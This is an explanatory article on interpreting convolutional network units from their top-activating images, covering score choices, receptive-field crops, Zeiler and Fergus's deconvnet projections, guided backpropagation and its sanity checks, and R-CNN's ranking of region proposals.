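# Reading neurons in convolutional networks from the images that activate them most

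## How a grid of top-activating images is made

A convolutional neural network passes an image through many layers of filters to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. The filters' weights come from training on large numbers of photographs rather than from a programmer, so nobody knows beforehand what a given filter responds to. One way to find out is to run a collection of pictures through the network, keep the few that produced the filter's highest values, and lay them out side by side. Nine dog faces, for example, suggest that the filter has something to do with dog faces. This layout is called a top-k grid, where k is the number of pictures, and each picture in it is called an exemplar.

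The method needs no labels and little mathematics beyond sorting, which helps explain why it is so common. The conclusions a viewer can draw from a grid depend a good deal on how it was made.

### Units and activation maps

The basic operation of these networks is convolution. A kernel, which is a small block of weights, slides across the image in regular steps. At each stop, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products to get one number. These numbers, arranged by position, form an activation map, with high values where the image resembles the pattern of the weights. A layer applies many kernels to the same input, and the output of each kernel is one channel. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose design many early experiments used, has 96 channels in its first convolutional layer, each with a map of 55 by 55 numbers. Its fifth convolutional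 layer has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 by 13.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows a convolution. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged: $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)=\max(0,h)$. Pooling then shrinks the map. AlexNet's pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 window. The next layer takes the smaller maps as its input, so its kernels combine patterns from the layer below over a wider area of the picture.

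All the numbers in one activation map come from the same weights applied at different places, so researchers usually treat the whole channel as a single neuron. They also call it a unit, a filter or a feature map.

### The physiologists' version

The idea of studying a neuron through the images that activate it most is older than convolutional networks. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light into their eyes. For about a month they made no progress using spots and rings. *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (Hubel, 1981) describes how, after three or four hours without a result from a cell they recorded for nine hours, they were pushing a glass slide with a black dot on it into the instrument when "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding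 to the faint, straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported studying 45 cells thoroughly, spending two to nine hours on each. One cell fired strongly at a vertical slit of light one degree wide and eight degrees long. The same slit had no effect when horizontal, and neither did a round spot that covered the cell's whole receptive field. As the experimenters turned the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its responses rose quickly to a maximum. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, call the images that strongly activate a cell its preferred stimuli, and describe the search for a network unit's top images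 as the same technique applied to a machine.

Hubel and Wiesel chose each stimulus based on the last response, and they could turn a slit by a few degrees while keeping its size and brightness fixed. Someone who makes a top-k grid instead ranks a fixed set of photographs. The set is far larger than any a physiologist could show a cat, but it may still lack the pattern the neuron responds to most strongly, as the spots and rings of 1958 lacked a straight line.

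### The procedure

The collection of photographs is the probe dataset. Often it is the set on which the network trained, or a set of test images from the same source. The steps are these:

1. Choose a unit. Selvaraju, in *CS 4803 / 7643*, a set of lecture slides on deep learning, takes channel 17 in a layer of 128 channels, each with a 13-by-13 map.
2. Run every image in the probe dataset through the network and record the unit's activation map for each.
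3. Reduce each map to a single number, the image score.
4. Sort the images by score, highest first.
5. Go down the list and strike out near-duplicates.
6. Keep the first k images that remain, and crop each to the region that could have produced the high activation.
7. Display the crops together.

Steps 3 to 6 amount to sorting a finite dataset by a target function $\mathcal{T}(x)$ in descending order and keeping the first k elements, in the notation of *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022). In *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, Lu and Perer (2022) applied the same method to a network they had trained on mammogram patches, so that radiologists could look at a unit's top patches and name the unit.

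Testing each unit on a large set of images, which Nguyen and colleagues consider a drawback, takes less computation and storage than it sounds. One pass through the dataset yields the maps of all units, and the program has to store only a score and a position for each unit and image.

Many written recipes omit step 5, but it can determine what a grid looks like. Photo collections contain the same picture at two sizes, or ten frames from one burst. Lu and Perer cut mammogram patches of 512 by 512 pixels from each suspicious region and moved the window by 256 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches share half their area. If one lesion activates a unit strongly, it may fill several places in the grid, and the apparent consistency then comes from a single patient. Crops from one photograph can also be near-duplicates, because neighbouring positions in an activation map cover nearly the same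 pixels. The usual remedy for this is to allow only one crop per image.

### From a map to a score

Of all the steps, the image score has the most influence on which pictures end up in the grid. Let $A_{ij}(x)$ be the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ when the network processes image $x$, and let the map have $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Three scores are in use:

$$s_{\max}(x)=\max_{i,j}A_{ij}(x)$$

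$$s_{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(x)$$

$$s_{\text{sq}}(x)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(x)^2$$

Some authors use the sum instead of the mean, which gives the same order as long as all maps have the same size. The squared norm, $s_{\text{sq}}$, is best known from DeepDream, a procedure that exaggerates whatever a layer already responds to in a picture. Selvaraju gives the sum of squared activations as DeepDream's objective. The same sum over a single channel ranks images for one unit.

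A made-up example shows how far the scores can disagree. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and four images produce these 2-by-2 maps:

| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Maximum | Mean | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a striped tie, far off | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 81 |
| B: striped wallpaper | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 82 |
| C: a zebra | 8, 6 | 1, 1 | 8 | 4 | 102 |
| D: a faintly ribbed curtain | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 26 |

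Ranking by the maximum gives the order A, C, B, D. Ranking by the mean gives B, C, D, A, so the tie falls from first place to last. The squared norm puts the zebra first, because squaring gives more weight to high values but the sum still covers the whole map. A grid with room for only one image would show a different one under each score, and a viewer might label the same unit "tie", "wallpaper" or "zebra".

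According to Achtibat and colleagues, images whose activation maps have a high sum are likely to show the unit's preferred content in several places, while those with a high maximum contain a small, strongly activating region, which can make them harder to interpret when the rest of the photograph shows something else. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) describes the mean as a measure of the amount of a feature. It also offers a version that keeps the standard deviation alongside the mean, because different maps can have the same mean. For example, the maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a mean of 2, but their standard deviations are about 3.5 and 0.

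Negative activations cause a separate problem if the score uses values from before the ReLU. A map that holds 5 in half its cells and −5 in the other half has a mean of zero, although part of the image excites the unit strongly. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) gives an extreme example, the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector whose weights add up to zero. When its outputs are summed over all positions, each inner pixel is multiplied by every weight once, so its contributions cancel and only pixels near the border affect the total. Ranking images by the raw mean would therefore not show that the filter detects edges. The paper instead takes local maxima first and averages those. Applying a ReLU before averaging may also be enough. The squared norm counts −5 the same as 5, so before the ReLU it can rank an image highly even though the image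 suppresses the unit.

Another option is to score an image by its activation at one fixed position in the map, such as the centre. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* (Olah et al., 2017) distinguishes this from a search over the entire channel, and uses the channel for most of its own pictures. Scoring by a fixed position favours photographs that happen to have the right thing in that spot.

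None of these scores accounts for how the rest of the network uses the activation. Achtibat and colleagues propose ranking images by relevance, an estimate of how much the unit contributed to a particular prediction, which they compute by passing the prediction backwards through the layers. They tried it on VGG-16, a deeper classifier than AlexNet, using units that responded to a watermark in photographs of safes. The images with the highest activation suggested, correctly but less specifically, that the units stood for white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed white strokes in written characters and, for one unit, also a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, depending on the class. A drawback of ranking by relevance is that the grid then depends on the class and the method for computing relevance, as well as on the unit.

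### Where the crop comes from

Each number in a deep activation map depends only on a square region of the input image, called its receptive field. The term comes from physiology, where Hubel and Wiesel used it for the patch of retina from which light could influence a cell. In a network, the kernel sizes and strides determine the square exactly. A stride is the number of positions a kernel moves at each step.

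Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the formula for a network in which each layer feeds only the next. If layer $l$ has kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, the receptive field of one value in layer $L$ has a side of

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

pixels. In words: start with one pixel, and let each layer add its kernel size less one, multiplied by the distance in input pixels between neighbouring cells of the map that the layer receives. That distance is the product of all the earlier strides. A ReLU works on one cell at a time, so it counts as a kernel of size 1 and adds nothing. For AlexNet the sum runs as follows.

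| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Spacing of its input cells, in pixels | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 |
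| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 163 + 2 × 16 = 195 |

The values for pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5 match the theoretical sizes that *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists for two networks of this design. A kernel three cells wide adds 8 pixels at pool1 and 32 at conv3, because each step between cells covers more of the image at conv3.

To place the crop, the program looks up where in the activation map the maximum occurred. Count positions from zero, and let $u$ be the column of the maximum. The crop then runs from pixel

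$$-P+uS \quad\text{to pixel}\quad -P+uS+r-1,$$

where $S$ is the product of all strides up to and including the layer, and $P$ is the accumulated padding, that is, the border of zeros that some layers add around their input so that the kernel can reach the edge. The same calculation with the row gives the top and bottom of the crop.

For a unit in AlexNet's conv3, the map is 13 by 13, the input image is 227 pixels wide, and $S$ is 16. The network pads the input of conv2 by two cells, spaced 8 pixels apart, and the input of conv3 by one cell, with a spacing of 16 pixels, so $P$ is 2 × 8 + 16 = 32. If the maximum lies in column 6, the middle column, the crop runs from pixel 64 to pixel 162, so it is 99 pixels wide and centred horizontally in the image. If the maximum lies in column 0, the crop runs from −32 to 66, and about a third of it falls on padding. The software then has to trim the crop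 or fill the gap with a plain colour.

Deeper in the network, most receptive fields extend past the edge of the image. For pool5, $S$ is 32 and $P$ is 64, the figures that Araujo and colleagues give for AlexNet. The pool5 map has six columns, whose crops start at pixels −64, −32, 0, 32, 64 and 96. Each crop is 195 pixels wide, so only the third and fourth fit within the image's width. The same is true of the rows, so only four of the map's 36 positions have a receptive field entirely inside the image.

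In later networks, calculating the receptive field no longer narrows down the region to show. Araujo and colleagues report receptive fields 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3 at their final feature maps, wider than these networks' usual input images. A grid for such a layer has to show whole images or mark the active region in some other way. Lu and Perer highlight the places where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile over all images. Whole images are also the natural choice with the mean score, since no single position accounts for it.

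The theoretical square is an upper limit. Pixels near its centre reach the unit by many more paths than pixels at its edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian bell curve and fills only a fraction of the square. Zhou and colleagues measured receptive fields by covering small parts of images and also found them smaller than the theory allows. A crop can therefore include much that had almost no effect on the activation, and the grid doesn't show which parts those are.

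### Nine images out of fifty thousand

The scores of one unit over the probe dataset form a distribution, and the grid shows its extreme upper tail. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 images, so a grid of nine shows the top 0.018 per cent. With the 1.3 million training images as the probe dataset, nine images are about 0.0007 per cent, so a grid of the same size shows a more extreme part of the tail. The maximum score makes the selection even more extreme because it takes only the highest activation across all positions in each image. For a conv5 unit with 169 positions, nine patches from 50,000 images are selected from 8.45 million activation values.

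The images that activate a unit most are good evidence of what it responds to most strongly, but poor evidence of its typical response. How much this matters depends on how far the network relies on the unit's lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this reliance in ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero, recorded how much the accuracy and the loss (the network's numerical error) changed for every ImageNet validation image, and averaged the two changes into what they call the unit's impact on that image. Then they ranked the images by the unit's mean activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top-ranked images.

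| Share of images, from the top | Share of the unit's total impact, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.522% |
| 2% | 10.22% |
| 10% | 31.42% |
| 50% | 77.46% |

The first row shows that an image among the top 15 has, on average, between eight and nine times the impact of an ordinary image, so the top is not an arbitrary place to look. Yet more than 99.7 per cent of the impact comes from other images. The top 15 account for a larger share in the last block of layers (0.319 per cent) than in the first layer (0.054 per cent). The measure probably understates the importance of the top images somewhat, because Oikarinen and Weng add up absolute values. Small changes in opposite directions therefore never cancel, and tens of thousands of middling images can add up to a large total even if each has a trivial effect.

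A different experiment supports the same conclusion. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided units' activations into five bands, masked one band at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking only the very highest activations, the range an earlier method had tried to explain, changed 12.9 per cent of predictions. Masking each of four bands changed between 11.6 and 13.8 per cent, and masking the fifth, made up largely of unspecialised activations, still changed 9.7 per cent.

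### Sensitivity and selectivity

When people look at a grid and say that a unit "detects dogs", they may mean that it is sensitive to dogs or that it is selective for them. Sensitivity is how much the unit's activation changes when a given feature of the image changes. Selectivity is how far the unit responds to one kind of content and not to others. Hubel and Wiesel had evidence of both. The response rose and fell as they turned the slit, which showed sensitivity to orientation, and the large round spot and the horizontal slit produced no response, which showed selectivity.

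A grid of top-activating images does not show how much a unit's activation changes when a feature is altered, so it does not measure the unit's sensitivity to any feature. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose top image shows a bird on a branch, where the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. Even if all nine images show birds on branches, the grid cannot separate the two, because nobody removed the branch and measured the activation again. The grid can suggest features to test, though even that may not be easy. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) notes that top patches sometimes hint at a unit's selectivity but that their common features can be difficult to identify.

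A grid gives evidence about a unit's selectivity only at the top of its activation range, and that evidence is stronger against selectivity than for it. If the nine images show unrelated things, the unit is not selective for any one of them, and some units do respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of content. Agreement among the nine is weaker evidence, because the unit may respond almost as strongly to other things. For example, a unit might reach values between 10 and 11 on the fifty pictures of pugs in the validation set, and between 9 and 10 on several thousand pictures of other dogs. All nine images would show pugs, and a careful viewer would label the unit "pug", although it is selective for dogs in general with a slight preference for pugs. The other dogs first appear at the fifty-first place in the ranking, so establishing selectivity requires knowing how the unit responds to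 images outside the grid.

### Making images instead of finding them

The main alternative to searching a dataset is synthetic feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, which constructs an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The procedure Nguyen and colleagues describe starts from random pixels $x_0$, calculates how the activation $a$ would change with each pixel, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it: $x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\partial a(x_t)/\partial x_t$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. After many repetitions the unit is highly active, but the image often looks like noise, so most versions add a penalty or constraint that favours smooth or natural-looking pictures. Olah and colleagues point out that the objective can be the same as in a dataset search, either a single position or a whole channel.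 Synthesis can reach patterns that no photograph in the probe dataset contains, and it does not need the training images, which are not always available. But the added constraint also shapes the image, whereas a real photograph shows something a camera recorded. A viewer of a synthetic image therefore has to work out which parts come from the unit and which from the constraint. Both methods look for maxima, but a synthetic image lies further from the unit's ordinary inputs than any exemplar.

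## Nine patches and their projections: Zeiler and Fergus, 2013

Showing nine images per unit became common practice after Zeiler and Fergus did so for four layers of an image classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Until then, researchers had mostly looked at the first layer, whose weights can be displayed as small pictures because its filters work directly on pixels. For higher layers, researchers could synthesise an image that activates a unit, but a single best image doesn't show how much the content can vary while the unit still responds. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show this variation, which they called invariance, so they displayed the nine strongest activations rather than just the strongest. Next to each grid of photographs they placed a second grid, meant to show which structures in each photograph had excited the unit.

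### The network and the two panels

Zeiler and Fergus used an eight-layer network that closely resembled AlexNet. Five layers were convolutional, and each unit in the other three took input from every unit in the layer below. They trained the network on ImageNet's training set for about 12 days on one graphics card. They then ran the validation set through it to find the exemplars, which therefore came from photographs it had not been trained on.

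Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units in layers 2 to 5, found the nine strongest activations for each, and cropped the corresponding patches. Picking units at random guards against showing only the tidy ones, although they still chose which to discuss in the text. The second panel shows each activation projected back to pixels. Each projection is a mostly grey picture, the same size as the patch, in which only some edges and textures stand out. The patches vary more than the projections because a patch includes everything the camera recorded in that square.

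### From one activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus made the projections with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the classifier's operations in reverse. Zeiler and other colleagues had proposed deconvnets in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels, but here the deconvnet is not trained and reuses the classifier's filters.

1. Run the photograph through the classifier. At each max-pooling step, record which position in each window held the largest value. These records are called switches.
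2. In the layer under study, set every activation to zero except the chosen one.
3. Unpool. Nobody can undo pooling exactly, but the switches show where the largest value in a window came from. Put the value back there and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify. Pass the result through a ReLU, which removes negative numbers.
5. Filter with the transposed kernels. Instead of combining all the values under a kernel into one number, the reverse step spreads one number over all the kernel's positions, multiplied by the weight for each, and overlapping contributions add up. In practice this means convolving with a kernel flipped vertically and horizontally.
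6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, skipping the unpooling where a layer has no pooling, until the result has the size of the input image.

Suppose a pooling window holds the values 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row. The switch records that the largest value was in the top right. If a 5 then arrives from the layer above, unpooling puts it in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere in the window. The projection uses none of the original four values. The photograph therefore affects the projection only through the switches and through the size and position of the one activation that step 2 leaves in place.

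*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that, except at the ReLU, this procedure is equivalent to backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much a network's output would change with each weight or pixel. Backpropagation blocks a signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative. In the 2014 conference version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus mention that they also tried backpropagation's rule and got much less clear pictures. They therefore chose their rule at least partly by how the results looked, which matters for the later criticism of the method.

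### What they read in each layer

The receptive field formula in the previous section gives the largest area that each unit's patches can cover. The table lists this area next to Zeiler and Fergus's descriptions.

| Layer | Units | Receptive field of the convolution, in pixels | What Zeiler and Fergus saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 27 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | 384 | 75 | Similar textures, such as mesh patterns; text |
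| 4 | 384 | 107 | Content more specific to a class: dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | 256 | 139 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the features form a hierarchy, becoming more invariant and more relevant to particular classes in higher layers. The grids support this, but part of the progression comes from the larger patches in those layers. A patch 27 pixels wide can fit a corner but seldom a whole keyboard, while a layer-5 patch spans about three fifths of the width of the 224-pixel input.

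Zeiler and Fergus also wrote the descriptions themselves. They did not ask other viewers to name the units, or test whether people can tell which part of an image matters, as later experimenters did.

### The unit that responded to grass

One unit in layer 5 shows why Zeiler and Fergus thought the projections were needed alongside the patches. The unit's nine patches seemed to have little in common because their foreground objects differed. A viewer who saw only the patches might have called the unit uninterpretable or named it after the most frequent object. The projections showed mostly the grass behind these objects, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the unit responds to background grass.

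The projections made it easier to notice the grass that was already visible in the patches. People tend to look at the main object in a photograph, especially in ImageNet, where most pictures show one labelled object near the centre. But training doesn't require a unit to respond to that object. Grass is also useful to a classifier, because it makes a cow or a golf ball more likely and a keyboard less likely.

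This is an example of the problem of correlated content. Things that often appear together in photographs also appear together in a top-k grid, whichever of them the unit responds to. The grass unit was easier to interpret because the foreground varied. If all nine patches had shown sheep on grass, most viewers would have written "sheep". The likelihood of such a grid depends on the probe dataset. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, and its top images are a random sample of the grassy photographs. If 70 per cent of grassy photographs contained an animal, all nine patches would show one only about 4 per cent of the time ($0.7^9\approx0.04$). If 95 per cent did, all nine would show one about 63 per cent of the time. A larger grid helps a little, but it can't separate two things that always appear together.

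The bird on a branch from the previous section poses the same problem, but Nguyen and colleagues separated the two. They synthesised images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. They then used a photo editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly. The new caption still mentioned a bird. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a strong correlation between birds and branches, either in the part that processes images or in the part that produces language. They tested a whole network instead of a single unit, but the same method works for units.

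*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) shows dataset images next to synthetic ones for single units. The photographs for one unit suggest that it detects baseballs, but it may respond to stripes, including the stitching. Another unit may respond to animal faces or to snouts, and a third to clouds or to fluffiness. In these examples, the alternative explanation is a part or texture of the object, so even a crop containing only the object would not show which explanation is right.

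The same doubt applies to the word "grass". The projections may have highlighted the right region, but the unit could be responding to the colour green, to fine vertical texture or to any evenly textured ground. Zeiler and Fergus did not report recolouring the grass or replacing it with gravel to see how the unit's activation changed.

### Using the pictures to redesign the network

Zeiler and Fergus also used their visualisations to look for faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts. Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, so thin stripes appear as broad ones that are not in the image. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the artefacts to the first layer's stride of 4. Sampling once every four pixels cannot correctly represent stripes that repeat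 more often than once every eight pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced AlexNet's first-layer kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the first-layer stride from 4 to 2. They increased the second-layer stride from 1 to 2, so the spacing of the cells was unchanged from the third layer on. The artefacts no longer appeared in the second-layer projections of the new network.

Accuracy also improved. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.2 to 16.5 per cent. Zeiler and Fergus call this a test result in their text, but their table lists both figures under the validation set. Compared with their own copy of AlexNet, which had an error of 18.1 per cent, the improvement was 1.6 points. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, so the filters may not account for all of the improvement.

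This is good evidence that looking at a network's features can lead to a better design. But it has little bearing on whether a label such as "grass" or "dog face" is right, because aliasing is a fault in the whole layer, and a viewer can recognise it without knowing what any unit responds to.

### Covering parts of the picture

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three test images. At each position, they recorded the total activation of the layer-5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image, and the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.

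| Image | What the unit's projection showed | Where covering most affected the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound with people | Faces | The dog |

When the square covered the region in the projection, the unit's activation dropped sharply. For the Pomeranian, the probability of the correct label dropped too. When the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". In the other two images, the region that most affected the unit's activation differed from the one that most affected the classifier's output, so a unit can respond strongly to something that contributes little to the final classification.

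Zeiler and Fergus took the drops in activation as validation of their other projections. The check does test sensitivity, which a grid does not, but it covers only three units, none of them the grass unit, and it tests only the location. A grey square over a dog's face removes the eyes, nose, fur and outline at once. Any method that marked roughly the right area would have passed, including one that copied the photograph within that area.

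### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found a limit of the deconvnet when they built a classifier without max pooling. Such a network has no switches, so the deconvnet receives almost no information about the photograph. It still produced clear patterns for the first three layers, but no recognisable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attributed this to the invariance of the higher units, which respond to many different patterns that no single picture can represent.

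Their solution, guided backpropagation, blocks a signal at a ReLU if either of the earlier rules would block it. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from above on the way back. Backpropagation passes on $R$ only if $y>0$, the deconvnet only if $R>0$, and guided backpropagation only if both are positive. The numbers in this example are made up:

| Forward input $y$ | Returning signal $R$ | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
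|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the third row shows, guided backpropagation leaves out negative returning signals, which come from parts of the image that lower the activation of the unit under study. It therefore shows only the parts that raise the activation. Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither their method nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient.

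They applied guided backpropagation to the ten patches that most strongly activated each of several units in the sixth and ninth convolutional layers, and obtained sharp pictures of parts of the patches. To compare the methods fairly, they added max pooling to the trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. The deconvnet may have suffered because the pooling was added only after training, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged quality by eye in all these comparisons. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, lists relatively high resolution as the chief strength of both methods.

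### Whether the projection reflects the unit or the photograph

A sharp picture of grass is useful only if a different unit would have given a different picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They noted that a projection depends on both the choice of unit and the information saved from the forward pass, which consists of the switches and, for guided backpropagation, a record of which ReLU inputs were positive. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the saved information fixed and changed only the unit. They projected from the most active unit, then from another picked at random, and then from a random, positively weighted mixture of all units.

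The three pictures barely differed. They were most alike for the output layer, but they were also clearly similar for the last pooling layer, which comes right after the grass unit's layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the saved information largely determines the result and that projections describe individual units poorly. Their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the 2013 ones, and they could not obtain the original network to find out why, so their setting does not exactly match Zeiler and Fergus's.

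They also observed that the photograph is already representative of the unit before any projection, because the search picked it for its high activation. Their result therefore doesn't make the patches less informative, but it weakens the inference that the highlighted part of each patch is what activates the unit. For the grass unit, the missing control would be to project the same nine patches from other layer-5 units. If those projections also showed grass, the grass in the original panel would be due mostly to the photographs and would be little evidence about the unit.

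Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained how a projection can look like the photograph even when the network has learned nothing. They considered a small network with random weights. Let $y$ be a patch of the image and $w$ a kernel whose weights come independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Guided backpropagation adds up, with positive coefficients, only those kernels that responded positively to the patch. Their average is

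$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, kernels that respond positively to a patch all resemble it slightly. Their differences are random and cancel out, so the sum looks like the patch. With enough kernels, the overlapping patches add up to an approximate copy of the input image, whichever output one starts from. Small kernels need fewer samples for this, which is why the effect is so strong in convolutional networks. The deconvnet gives only noise in the same network, but behaves much like guided backpropagation once there is max pooling, because the switches mostly point to positive responses.

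The experiments of Nie and colleagues agreed with the theory. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat in fine detail. For a trained VGG-16, they made projections from two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much smaller for these two methods than for the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.

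These last two tests concern output units. Part of the explanation for trained networks relies on the fully connected layers, where the incoming weights of different units have very similar distributions, so it does not necessarily apply to a unit in the third or fourth convolutional layer. The experiment by Mahendran and Vedaldi is more relevant to convolutional units.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared projections from trained and damaged networks. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. The guided backpropagation picture of a bird stayed the same throughout, and it looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore describes guided backpropagation as close to an edge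 detector.

That description goes somewhat too far. Nie and colleagues found that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the image, particularly the background, which random layers keep. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had influenced the earlier test. If a photograph contains one centred object, the method may highlight it for both a random network and a trained one, so the similarity isn't evidence against the method. They placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both pictures when applied to an untrained one.

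So the projections do depend on what a network has learned, at least when the picture contains something for it to ignore. But Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks on the same picture. They did not test whether different units in one network give different projections of the same patch, which anyone reading a grid needs to know.

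## Treating a unit as an object detector: the R-CNN units and the search for "grandmother cells"

Zeiler and Fergus used projections to show which part of each patch mattered. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) cut the photographs into smaller regions instead of using projections. They ranked millions of regions by the activation of one unit, as though the unit were an object detector, a program that finds and names objects in a picture. A year later, two of the same researchers measured how well single units detect objects and found that only a few did so well. Later tests on other classes and networks gave mostly the same result.

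### Ranking ten million regions

Girshick and colleagues had built the object detection system R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features". For each photograph, an algorithm named selective search proposes about 2,000 overlapping rectangles that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches or squashes each rectangle to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through a network with AlexNet's design. A separate classifier for each kind of object then scores the network's output. The researchers trained the network on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller collection of photographs with boxes around objects of 20 classes.

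Their procedure for looking at a unit had five steps:

1. Take the region proposals from the VOC 2007 test photographs, about 10 million in total, which played no part in the training.
2. Run each region through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Sort the regions from highest to lowest.
4. Remove near-duplicates by non-maximum suppression.
5. Show the top 16 regions, each with its activation value and an outline of the unit's receptive field.

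Non-maximum suppression goes down the sorted list and drops any region that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two squares 100 pixels wide, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Without suppression, a single face could fill all 16 places, because many of the 2,000 rectangles in a photograph enclose it with slightly different margins.

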